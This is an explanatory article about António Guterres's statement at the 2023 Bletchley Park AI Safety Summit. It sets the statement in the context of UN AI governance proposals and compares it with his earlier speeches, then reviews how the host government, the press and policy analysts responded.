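# António Guterres's remarks at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

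## The UN and AI governance before the summit, June to October 2023

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, spoke on 2 November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park. In his published text for the occasion ("the statement"), he argued that the world could govern artificial intelligence on the principles of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, and that the UN should be at the centre of the work. He attended as a guest, and the British government had set a narrower agenda than the one he had been putting forward since June, when he told reporters that he would favour an international agency for AI.

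### The powers of the Secretary-General

Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer", in charge of its staff, and forbids him to take instructions from any government. His one political power under the chapter is in Article 99, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. The chapter gives him no power to make rules for states or companies. The UN says in its description of the post that a Secretary-General would fail if he did not take careful account of member states' concerns, though it also expects him to disagree with them at times.

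A Secretary-General therefore has to rely on influence. The holder can call people together, put proposals to governments, appoint advisers and speak in public, but treaties and new agencies have to come from the member states. *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes two international lawyers, Simon Chesterman and Thomas Franck, on how the holder can end up as "an errand boy and punching bag". It also lists AI among the subjects on which Guterres has been outspoken.

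### An international agency for AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, became widely known after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By June 2023, several hundred researchers and executives, including some leading developers, had signed a public warning that ranked the danger from AI alongside that of nuclear war. At a press conference on disinformation on 12 June, a reporter asked Guterres why the UN did not use its convening power on AI at once. According to the transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he replied that a member state had already announced an AI summit for that year and that the UN would support it and "not be competing for summits". He said a summit needed serious preparation, so he planned instead to appoint a high-level advisory body after the UN's September meetings.

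He then said he would favour an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the IAEA has deep technical knowledge and some limited regulatory functions. He added that only member states, not the UN's own staff, could create such a body. He also doubted that fixed rules would work for most of the field, since norms that governments agree on today may soon be out of date. He thought treaties suited a few red lines, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human agency. For the rest, he preferred codes of conduct and other non-binding norms that governments, companies, scientists and civil society would keep revising together.

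Guterres held that the world had to take the warnings of catastrophe seriously, but that they must not distract from the harm digital technology was already doing through hate speech, disinformation and the loss of privacy. He kept this position through the autumn, though his emphasis changed.

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July, at a meeting called by Britain, which held the presidency that month. According to the record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres listed several dangers: cyberattacks on infrastructure and on the UN's own peacekeeping operations, deepfakes, malfunctioning systems, and the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. He said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that governments that failed to act on these risks would be derelict in their duty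 to present and future generations. He argued that the UN Charter's concern for "succeeding generations" gave the organization a clear mandate to deal with long-term global risks, including those posed by AI.

Guterres told the UN Security Council that governing AI would be hard for three reasons. Powerful models were already available to the public; AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical agents, could cross borders and leave almost no trace; and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. He nevertheless welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help countries benefit from AI and contain its risks, and to "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". As a first step, he said he would convene an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

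His most specific request was for states to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a binding treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. He also asked for agreement that humans should never give up control of nuclear weapons.

Council members did not unite in support of a new entity. China's ambassador supported a central coordinating role for the UN. Japan's minister praised the UN's ability to bring people together but also pointed to a process Japan had begun in the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large advanced democracies. Mozambique's representative went furthest, supporting a treaty between governments, but only if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. According to the UN's meeting summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront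 New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, the American representative spoke about talks with leading AI companies and a political declaration on military AI that the United States had proposed. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told the Council about the coming summit.

### Three models for a new body

Guterres named three existing organisations as possible inspirations. The IAEA uses technical measures known as safeguards to verify that states use nuclear material and technology only for peaceful purposes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) helps governments agree on technical standards for aviation, which each state then writes into its own regulations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change for governments, but does no research of its own and does not tell policymakers what to do (IPCC,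 2024).

For AI, choosing between them means deciding how much power states would hand over. An agency modelled on the IAEA would need something to inspect. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute, reported the objection that the nuclear system is already under strain and that the inputs to AI would be harder to monitor than the very specific materials nuclear power requires. Guterres had raised much the same difficulty when he told the Council that AI tools leave little trace.

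An international inspector would have less to do under the aviation model, because it works through national governments. ICAO audits its 193 member states' capacity to oversee aviation, including their laws and resources, and leaves the oversight of airlines and airports to the states. Chatham House suggested that a version for AI might start with a small group of countries that would sign up to minimum standards and then restrict AI imports from, and trade with, countries outside the group. That would give the standards some force, but it would fit poorly with the universal approach Guterres was asking for, at least until most countries had joined.

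A panel like the IPCC would be the easiest of the three to set up. Two UN organisations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988, and a body that only assesses evidence does not threaten any country's sovereignty. However, governments may ignore it. Critics also complain that the IPCC is slow, which would be a more serious fault in AI, where the evidence changes within months.

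Guterres named all three organisations, which left open whether he wanted inspection, common standards or shared knowledge. He seemed to move towards shared knowledge in *World Needs 'Statesmanship, Not Gamesmanship and Gridlock'*, his address to the General Assembly on 19 September. He mentioned the same organisations but said only that "some" had called for considering a new entity, which could be a source of information and expertise for member states. He dropped the July language about administering mechanisms of monitoring and governance. He said the UN stood ready to host discussions, depending on what member states decided.

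### A summit on frontier AI

Britain had meanwhile decided to focus its own summit on frontier AI. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official introduction to the event, defined this as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. A UK Government discussion paper explained that in 2023 this mainly meant large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The summit would also cover some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities.

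The summit's agenda covered two categories of risk: misuse, such as a criminal or terrorist using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that might not act on their builders' values and intentions. The UK Government acknowledged other harms, including misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but thought that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle them. It said it chose the narrow focus because the technology was moving fast and the dangers were new, and it capped attendance at around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, made a similar case to the General Assembly in September. He warned of a global race in which companies and countries would push the technology as far and as fast as they could, according to the UN News report *World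 must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of AI, objected that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice leave every existing AI system outside international governance, although existing systems were already causing significant harm. The British government answered that other forums were dealing with those harms. That answer is fair only if they were. The government's introduction named the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7, but not the UN. The list was illustrative, and an announcement by the UK Government (2023) on 4 September had put the UN first in a longer list, so the omission may mean little. Still, most countries belong to none of the four, and Chatham House pointed out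 that only a few rich countries and laboratories could build frontier AI, while the risks potentially fell on everyone.

### The Advisory Body

Guterres launched his High-Level Advisory Body on AI ("the Advisory Body") in New York on 26 October, a week before he was due at Bletchley Park. He had told the General Assembly to expect the appointments in September, so the launch was a month late. On the same day as the launch, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a national AI Safety Institute to monitor the technology's development and risks.

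Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, co-chaired the advisory body, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. GZERO Media's *The UN takes on AI* (2023) gave 38 members, but the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the web page for the group's final report, gives 39, from 33 countries, and says that the UN chose them from more than 2,000 nominations. The figure of 39 is correct, since it matches the names on the list that the UN published at the launch, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). That list includes Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology, and leaving him out would give 38.

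The list was multistakeholder, the UN's term for a mix of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It included executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, a minister from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore's chief AI officer. Two members came from Chinese institutions, including Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Security Council in July, and another came from a university in Moscow. Other members included Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Abeba Birhane, who advised the Mozilla Foundation on AI accountability. All served in a personal capacity, so governments and companies did not have to stand by the group's recommendations.

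Guterres, in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, his remarks at the launch, asked for preliminary recommendations in three areas by the end of 2023:

- the international governance of AI;
- a shared understanding of its risks and challenges;
- the ways in which AI could speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 targets that UN members have set for 2030.

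That gave the members about two months. According to the UN press release *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023), they would first meet the next day and make their final recommendations in summer 2024. The recommendations were meant to inform the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting planned for September 2024, and negotiations there on a Global Digital Compact, a proposed agreement on digital cooperation. In July Guterres had promised a report on the options by the end of the year, but the year-end document would now be only a first instalment.

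His tone had also changed. At the launch, Guterres recalled watching a video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak, as an example of both the promise and the danger of AI. Then, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", he said that malicious use could already undermine trust in institutions, weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy. He also stressed that the concentration of expertise in a few companies and countries could deepen global inequality. This was close to his position in June and consistent with what he had told the Security Council, but he did not mention the existential risks he had cited in July. The summit was a week away, and its agenda included the loss of control over advanced AI.

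### Other initiatives of that autumn

Governments also acted on AI outside the UN in October. On 18 October China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. On 30 October the G7 countries published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of the Hiroshima Process that Japan had mentioned in the Security Council. The same day, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government.

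On 1 November, the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK published. The declaration recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It commits the signatories to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, each according to its own circumstances, but it creates no institution or binding rule. It endorses cooperation through "existing international fora" without naming any, and mentions the UN only once, in a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals. The only meetings it names for future work are the AI Safety Summits themselves.

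## What Guterres said at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023

In his published text for the summit, *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), which runs to about 850 words, Guterres began by calling the speed of AI unprecedented and said it would "never move as slowly as today". He had used nearly the same line in the Security Council in July. He said the gap between AI and its governance was wide and growing.

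Guterres's central claim was that the risks of AI are still emerging and demand new solutions, but "they do not demand new principles". He said governments should take their principles from the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a list of basic rights that the General Assembly adopted in 1948. A week earlier, in the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he had tied the new body's work to the values of the Charter alone. At Bletchley Park he added the Declaration and said both urgently had to become part of AI safety. He did not cite an article of either text or mention them again.

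### Three areas for action

Guterres first addressed what he called today's threats. He said powerful models had come out over the past year "with little consideration for the safety and security of users", but did not name the companies responsible. He said each such release increased the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists, damage to security or to the integrity of information, loss of human control over the technology, and its development in unintended directions. He asked for "frameworks" to deal with these risks but did not say whether he meant laws, technical standards or voluntary commitments.

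The second area was AI's long-term consequences. Guterres listed disruption to jobs and economies, a loss of cultural diversity if algorithms perpetuate stereotypes, and geopolitical tension if a few countries and companies hold most of the technology. He said nearly all advanced AI chips came from "one of the most geopolitically sensitive places on earth", presumably Taiwan. He also listed new kinds of weapon that use AI, the deliberate misuse of AI in biotechnology, and the damage that misinformation, manipulation and surveillance could do to democracy and human rights. He wanted frameworks to monitor and analyse these trends in order to prevent them.

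This way of sorting the risks is unusual, since people arguing about AI in 2023 more often treated loss of control as a future risk and job losses, bias and surveillance as present ones. Guterres may have sorted them by cause, counting every risk raised by careless releases as current because companies were already releasing models carelessly, even if the harm itself was distant. Misinformation still appears in both of his lists. And in July, according to *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he had said that the UN's human rights chief was alarmed by evidence that AI can amplify bias and enable new levels of surveillance, which sounds like a present concern.

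The order of his remarks suited the summit, however. He mentioned misuse and loss of control, the two subjects of the British agenda, in his first area. Most of what he said after that concerned harms that the British government had left to other forums.

Guterres was most emphatic about the third area, inequality: "This is not a risk; it's a reality." He cited a recent report in which no African country ranked in the top 50 for AI preparedness and 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring countries were African. He did not name the report, but *Secretary-General*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), attributes the finding to Oxford Insights, a British consultancy.

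The figures match those in *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues, 2022), which ranked 181 countries for Oxford Insights. Mauritius was the highest African country at 57th, followed by Egypt at 65th and South Africa at 68th. The bottom 25 consisted of 21 sub-Saharan African countries, Haiti, Yemen, Syria and Afghanistan.

"AI preparedness" loosely describes what the index covered. Rogerson and colleagues assessed how ready each government was to use AI in public services, using 39 indicators of the government, the local technology sector, and data and infrastructure. They did not measure how well a country could cope with the dangers of AI. The index supports what Guterres went on to say about infrastructure. Sub-Saharan countries scored 29.38 on average, compared with 44.61 worldwide, and Rogerson and colleagues noted that most people in the region still had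 no mobile internet, partly because devices and data cost too much.

The first half of his claim still narrowly held in the 2025 edition. Egypt ranked first in Africa and 51st of 195 countries, its communications ministry announced in Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026). Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who wrote the new edition, ranked Nigeria 70th, up from 97th in 2022. But they had changed the question to how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, so their rankings are not strictly comparable with those from 2022.

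Guterres said AI could greatly help developing economies that were still recovering from the pandemic and struggling with debt. It could help governments to budget, businesses to expand, climate scientists to predict droughts and storms, and ordinary people to get healthcare and education. Every country and community would need access to AI and its supporting infrastructure, and he called for "a systematic effort" to provide it. He did not suggest what this would cost or who should pay. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023), an Associated Press report, described a smaller British effort, a $100 million fund with American and other backing, meant to help African countries share in the benefits of AI.

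### The case for global oversight

In the second half of the statement Guterres moved from the risks to who should govern them. Various organisations had already written more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, he said, and these had much in common. He gave no source for the number. By his account there was broad agreement on five requirements. AI applications must be:

- reliable;
- transparent;
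- accountable;
- overseen by humans;
- capable of being shut down.

People can agree on these words and still want different things. "Transparent" might mean that the developer publishes the training data, or only that the system tells users they are talking to a machine. The last requirement looks the most concrete, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can meet it by switching the model off. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), other people can run copies on their own machines, and nobody can be sure of stopping them all. Guterres had raised much the same problem in July, but he did not mention it at Bletchley Park.

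He argued that without global oversight there was "a real risk of incoherence and gaps". The more the 100 sets of principles have in common, the weaker the argument about incoherence. The argument about gaps is stronger, because a company or country that has adopted none of the principles is free to ignore them all, and a group of willing governments can do little about it. But in the next sentence Guterres asked only for "a sustained, structured conversation" about risks, challenges and opportunities. That is much less than oversight, which would normally mean somebody can demand information and act on it.

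Guterres offered the UN as the place for the conversation about AI because every country can take part. He called the Advisory Body "truly universal" and said universality meant that no country or group of countries could dominate. That overstated the body's reach, because its members came from only 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, so they did not represent those countries.

Guterres said the Advisory Body would begin by examining models of technology governance that had worked in the past, to see which might suit AI. It would consider how to link up with work under way in the European Union and the G7, and could draw on the State of the Science report on frontier AI that Britain had proposed. Its year-end recommendations would cover the three areas he had set at the launch, though he widened the third from the Sustainable Development Goals to "making AI work for all of humanity".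 The recommendations would feed into the Global Digital Compact and, through it, the Summit of the Future.

In this way, Guterres said, the body's work would embed AI governance in intergovernmental processes and in "an established global Summit". That summit had not yet taken place, so "established" overstated its status. He may have meant to contrast it with the British summit, which had no standing in the UN system. Working through intergovernmental processes makes sense for a Secretary-General, who needs member states to adopt his experts' proposals.

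### What existing principles require of a developer

Guterres had good grounds for thinking that the older texts apply broadly. Article 23 of the Universal Declaration includes a right to work and to protection against unemployment, which bears on his worry about jobs. Article 27 gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life and to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, which is close to his whole argument about inequality. The Charter fits less well. It obliges states to settle their disputes peacefully and to refrain from the threat or use of force. Its preamble includes the phrase "succeeding generations", which Guterres had relied on in July for a mandate over long-term risks, but the preamble is about saving those generations from war.

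The main difficulty is that the obligations in the texts fall mainly on governments, while private companies build most frontier AI. The Charter is a treaty between states. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, and much of its legal force comes from later treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Many lawyers also think parts of it have become customary law, which binds states because they have long accepted it as law. Companies meet these obligations through whatever laws their governments enact.

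Guterres had mentioned privacy among the concerns about AI when he launched the Advisory Body. Suppose a company copies a large part of the public web to train a chatbot. Some of the pages contain a woman's address and details of her illness, and the chatbot later repeats them to a stranger. Under Article 12 of the Declaration, she has a right not to suffer "arbitrary interference" with her privacy and a right to legal protection against it. But she cannot sue the company under the Declaration. She needs a national law, and it may be unclear which country's law applies if she, the company and the stranger are in different countries.

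Even with a good law, someone has to decide whether copying a public page interferes with her privacy, and whether the interference is arbitrary if she posted the details herself. If she wins, the company might have to block the answer, remove the page from future training data, or retrain the model without it, which could be very expensive. Two governments could settle these questions in opposite ways and both claim to be following Article 12.

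Guterres could fairly answer that these are the "new solutions" he was asking for and that the principle still holds. But then nearly all the disagreement is about the solutions, and he offered little on those. He did not say who should write the rules, what a developer would have to show before releasing a model, or who would check.

Guterres did not mention the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which would have helped. The Human Rights Council endorsed these principles in 2011, and under them companies should avoid infringing people's rights and look for harms their business might cause. They are not binding, but they are addressed to companies as well as states. Guterres also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, although he had cited it in July as an entry point for governance.

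AI probably also needs some new principles. Neither the Charter nor the Declaration requires that humans be able to shut a machine down. One could derive that requirement from the right to life, but only by adding several assumptions about what the machine might do. In July Guterres had himself urged states to agree on a "general principle" that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons. He might call that an application of the Charter's aim of keeping the peace. If so, the difference between a new principle and a new application of an old one is too small to matter much.

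The better defence of his claim is political. Every UN member accepted the Charter when it joined, and no state voted against the Declaration in 1948, although eight abstained. A new negotiation over the values that should govern AI could take years, and some governments would use it to weaken rights they find inconvenient. Starting from agreed texts lets governments go straight to the practical questions, and makes it harder for any of them to argue that they have no duties concerning AI until there is an AI treaty. This is a strong reason for a Secretary-General to take the position he did, but it gives an engineer very little help in deciding whether to release a model.

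### Changes since July

The statement is much more cautious than the speech Guterres had given to the Security Council three and a half months earlier.

| Subject | Security Council, 18 July | Summit statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| New institution | Welcomed calls for a new UN entity | Proposed none; the Advisory Body would study past models |
| Autonomous weapons | Asked for a binding ban on some types, with talks finished by 2026 | Listed "dangerous new AI-enabled weapons" as a longer-term harm; no treaty |
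| Nuclear weapons | Asked states to agree that humans must keep control | No mention |
| Existential risk | Cited warnings from the creators of generative AI | No mention; the nearest item is loss of control |
| Role of companies | Named the private sector's leading role as a difficulty for governance | Criticised careless releases; gave companies no specific duties |

Guterres did not explain the changes, and some have innocent explanations. He had just asked the Advisory Body to report on governance options, and would have undercut it by announcing his own preference a week later. Arms control is also more a matter for the Security Council than for a summit on commercial AI models.

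Neither reason explains his silence on existential risk. Britain had organised the meeting around the most capable systems, and according to Kinnard, Sunak said there that AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Judging by their public statements, the prime minister was now more alarmed than the Secretary-General. This continued the change of tone at the October launch. Guterres may have thought that most UN members cared more about jobs, inequality and access. This is a guess, but it would fit the statement, which has more on inequality than on either of the other two areas.

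### The published text and the spoken words

How much of the text Guterres read aloud is uncertain, because the leaders' sessions were largely closed. According to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in United Kingdom, 1-2 November*, he arrived in London from Kathmandu late on the evening of 1 November and held private meetings the next day, including one with Sunak. That afternoon he joined sessions on AI safety priorities and on concrete steps to make frontier AI safe.

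The trip report introduces its summary of the statement with the words "On the occasion of the summit, the Secretary-General said", which could describe either a speech or a text that his staff handed out. The United Nations' *Highlights of the Noon Briefing by Stephane Dujarric* (2023), a summary of his spokesman's briefing that day, contains the same phrase. The wording is weak evidence either way, since the trip report also misdates Guterres's departure from London to 22 October, ten days before he arrived.

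Other UN accounts describe a speech. UNRIC describes him as "speaking on the second day of the summit", and UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) describes him as "addressing" it. That headline goes further than the text, in which he warned of incoherence and gaps but did not weigh AI's risks against its rewards. The UN's website labels the July speech "as delivered", but the Bletchley Park entry in United Nations' *Latest Statements* has no such label.

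If Guterres gave the speech in one of the leaders' sessions, he would have been telling a small group of governments chosen by the host that no such group should dominate. Kinnard reported that China did not attend the second day, which Britain had set aside for a small group of countries "with shared values", and that Sunak held a roundtable with politicians from the EU, the UN, Italy, Germany, France and Australia.

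Kinnard's story also contains a remark that is missing from the published text. In it, Guterres recalled that the computing breakthroughs at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, had helped to defeat Nazism. He then called the threat from AI "more insidious" and said it "could be just as dangerous". The quotation seems to appear only in copies of the Associated Press story. UN News mentioned the codebreakers and the Nazi codes in its own description of the place, but did not attribute any comparison to Guterres.

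The discrepancy is unexplained. The other lines Kinnard quotes, on the speed of AI and the gap in governance, match the published text word for word, so the Associated Press probably had a copy of the statement or a good recording. Guterres may have added the remark as he spoke or made it to reporters elsewhere that day, or his staff may have cut it from an earlier draft. If the quotation is accurate, he was much more alarmed in person than in the text the UN published, and closer to the view he had expressed in July.

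## How the host, the press and analysts responded, November 2023 to August 2024

The British government welcomed Guterres and his Advisory Body but did not base its plans on either. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which closed the event, Sunak said every country had promised, with "the support of the UN Secretary General", to nominate experts for the State of the Science report. He said the idea came from how governments had set up the IPCC. In his published text, Guterres said only that the report could help inform the Advisory Body's work.

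### The summit's documents

The comparison with the IPCC fits the report's method better than the way it was set up and run. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a review that, like the IPCC, would summarise existing research, in this case on frontier AI, and make no policy recommendations. The document lists 29 countries, including China, as well as the EU. Two UN organisations founded the IPCC, whereas Britain chose this report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and provided its secretariat. The other countries would advise through a panel of experts.

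Bengio also sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, so the two efforts had a personal link. The British government expected the report to inform the work of Guterres's Advisory Body. It repeated this in its note on his meeting with Sunak, *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), writing that the body's recommendations would draw on the summit's discussions and on the report "driven by the UK". Guterres had put the Advisory Body "at the centre of a global network" in his statement, whereas the British plan treated it as one of the report's readers.

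The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) was Britain's non-binding account of the talks. The government reported that participants had welcomed the "potential role" of the Advisory Body and its diverse, expert membership. Ministers also saw "potential for complementarity" between the State of the Science report and the work of the Advisory Body, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD. This treated Guterres's body as equal to two organisations to which most countries do not belong. Britain and others described those two more warmly, as "vital". The warmer wording was partly reasonable, since the OECD had published AI principles in 2019 and the Advisory Body was a week old.

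Guterres had more support on the substance. Many participants wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as the risks of frontier AI. Some suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. These ideas would have given some content to the "frameworks" he had asked for. Britain put them on a list of eight subjects for later summits, with equity listed last.

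The most practical agreement of the day, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was between ten countries, the EU and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UN was not involved. The governments said they would plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in their own capacity to test models. They would also work towards shared methods and, where it was safe, pass results to countries where a model would be used. The companies accepted that developers are responsible for safety testing, and according to the Chair's Summary they agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" among "like-minded governments" and companies, but it created no legal duties.

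The UN was not a party to the agreement, which is understandable because the agreement was about governments testing models developed in their own countries, and the UN has no jurisdiction over any developer. But having a developer cannot have been a requirement for joining, since seven of the ten countries were home to none of the ten companies. Guterres attended a session on making frontier AI safe that afternoon and may have been in the room for the agreement.

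China was not a party to the agreement on testing either, although it was part of the one on the science report. Agence France-Presse (AFP), in a report carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, said Britain had not invited China to the more sensitive discussions on the second day. However, the Reuters report *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (Coulter and Sandle, 2023) cited the Chinese science ministry as saying that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had joined a ministerial roundtable that Thursday, though not the public events.

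Axios' *UN deadlocked over regulating AI* (2023) had pointed out in September that the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe all excluded China by default, which the UN cannot do. Guterres could have used this to argue for the UN's role, but he did not. Britain had partly addressed the problem by inviting China for the first day of the summit.

A week after the summit, the British technology department reported on it to Parliament. Its statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), covers the Bletchley Declaration, the testing agreement, Bengio's report and the new AI Safety Institute. It does not mention Guterres or the UN.

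### Press coverage

AFP gave Guterres the most prominence. Its story in Prothom Alo opened with his call for a "united, sustained, global response" to the threats from AI, and the South African broadcaster eNCA ran what seems to be an earlier version under the headline *UN chief leads calls for 'united' response to AI threats*. Guterres's published text has "strategy" instead of "response", and AFP also quoted that wording later in the same story. He may have used both words, or a reporter may have misquoted him.

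The Associated Press led with Sunak's claim that the summit would tip the balance in favour of humanity. Kinnard covered Guterres only after the American vice president, Kamala Harris, and gave most space to his reported comparison with Nazism. Coulter and Sandle did not mention him in their Reuters report. They described a contest for leadership between the United States, the EU and China, and quoted the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, who said it would be a failure for everyone if one country had all the technology and all the companies. Guterres had made a similar point about concentration.

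Several other outlets only relayed the UN's own material. La Voce di New York (2023) repeated in Italian the UN News headline about risks outweighing rewards, which was not Guterres's wording. The Tunisian magazine L'Économiste Maghrébin (2023) quoted the UN's French news site. The Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune printed excerpts from the statement as an opinion piece, *UN principles and AI safety* (2023). Guterres's remarks therefore reached some readers in developing countries, but with little independent reporting or criticism.

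Very little commentary addressed Guterres's statement. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quoted Wu's call for developing countries to have more voice in AI governance, but nothing from Guterres. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, did not discuss his statement either. It reported that South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had used his speech on the first day to call for an international AI organisation under the UN. Lee's proposal went further than Guterres's request, and his government was about to co-host the next summit.

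### The dispute over a central role

GZERO Media was an exception. In a short item on the speech, it said the UN had plenty of experience in restraining nuclear and chemical weapons but "much less authority" over powerful or rogue software. This is correct, although the authority over weapons comes from treaties that states chose to join, and states could in principle write one for AI. Guterres had been blunter about the UN's weakness in September, when, according to Axios, he told CNN that it "has no power at all" to bring the superpowers together. In the same week he called for "some global entity" able to monitor and regulate AI, which went further than his address to the General Assembly.

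GZERO's founder, Ian Bremmer, was on the executive committee of the Advisory Body (Bremmer and Schaake, 2024). In December 2023, he and the committee's other members argued in *What Global AI Governance Must Do* (Bremmer, Artigas et al., 2023) that only the UN had the "inclusive legitimacy" to organise a global response. They found the efforts of the G7, the EU and the United States encouraging, but none was universal, and a handful of chief executives in a few countries were driving the technology. They also thought the world would need ways to monitor dangerous incidents and perhaps to enforce rules. Legitimacy helps with monitoring, because governments may report incidents more readily to a body they trust, but it does much less for enforcement.

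This argument was already being made in 2020, when *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* drew on the history of other international regimes and concluded that much depends on design. A powerful, adaptable institution with a manageable mandate would help, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

Most analysts in Washington and Brussels preferred several institutions to a single one. In February, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) argued for a "distributed and iterative" approach in *Should the UN govern global AI?*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They thought that nobody yet understood the risks well enough to settle on one regulator, and that putting shared principles into practice would take many trials by companies as well as governments. The commentary also noted that building the IAEA had taken decades and several treaties. They still regarded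 the UN as essential because it could bring together more countries than any rival and spread access to AI, but they objected to it displacing other efforts and to making a single governing body the goal for the foreseeable future.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a workshop with the Advisory Body in the same month. Its summary, *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024), includes a suggestion that the UN might help organise future AI Safety Summits, which would have brought the British process closer to what Guterres wanted. But participants shared the doubt that a panel like the IPCC would suit such a fast-moving field, and saw a wider tension between building legitimate consensus and keeping pace with the technology. They also noted that an AI company does not have to share information to enter the market, so it has little reason to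 cooperate with an international body, a difficulty that the comparison with aviation tends to hide.

In March the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) declared that the search for a single institution "has faded". A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, with UN treaties, the IPCC, development banks and groups of cities all involved. The Carnegie paper gives three reasons why this suits AI:

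- governments need to make progress on science, access and military uses at the same time;
- they can choose the members of each group to fit its subject;
- they can start with voluntary norms and need not wait for treaties.

The paper also acknowledges that without an institution in charge, a regime complex can produce incoherence, gaps and duplication, and let governments that dislike the rules in one forum turn to another. Guterres had warned of incoherence and gaps in his remarks at Bletchley Park. Carnegie agreed about the danger but thought that shared principles and wide participation could contain it without a central authority.

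The sharpest criticism came in August 2024, after a draft of the Advisory Body's final report leaked. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, objected that the draft would make the UN Secretariat a "superstructure" over work others were already doing. He thought a body of 193 countries with very different interests would be slow and would accentuate geopolitical divisions. He also accused the Advisory Body of assuming that a need for global cooperation implies a need for global governance. He wanted the UN to concentrate on access to AI and on training, where its broad membership is a clear advantage.

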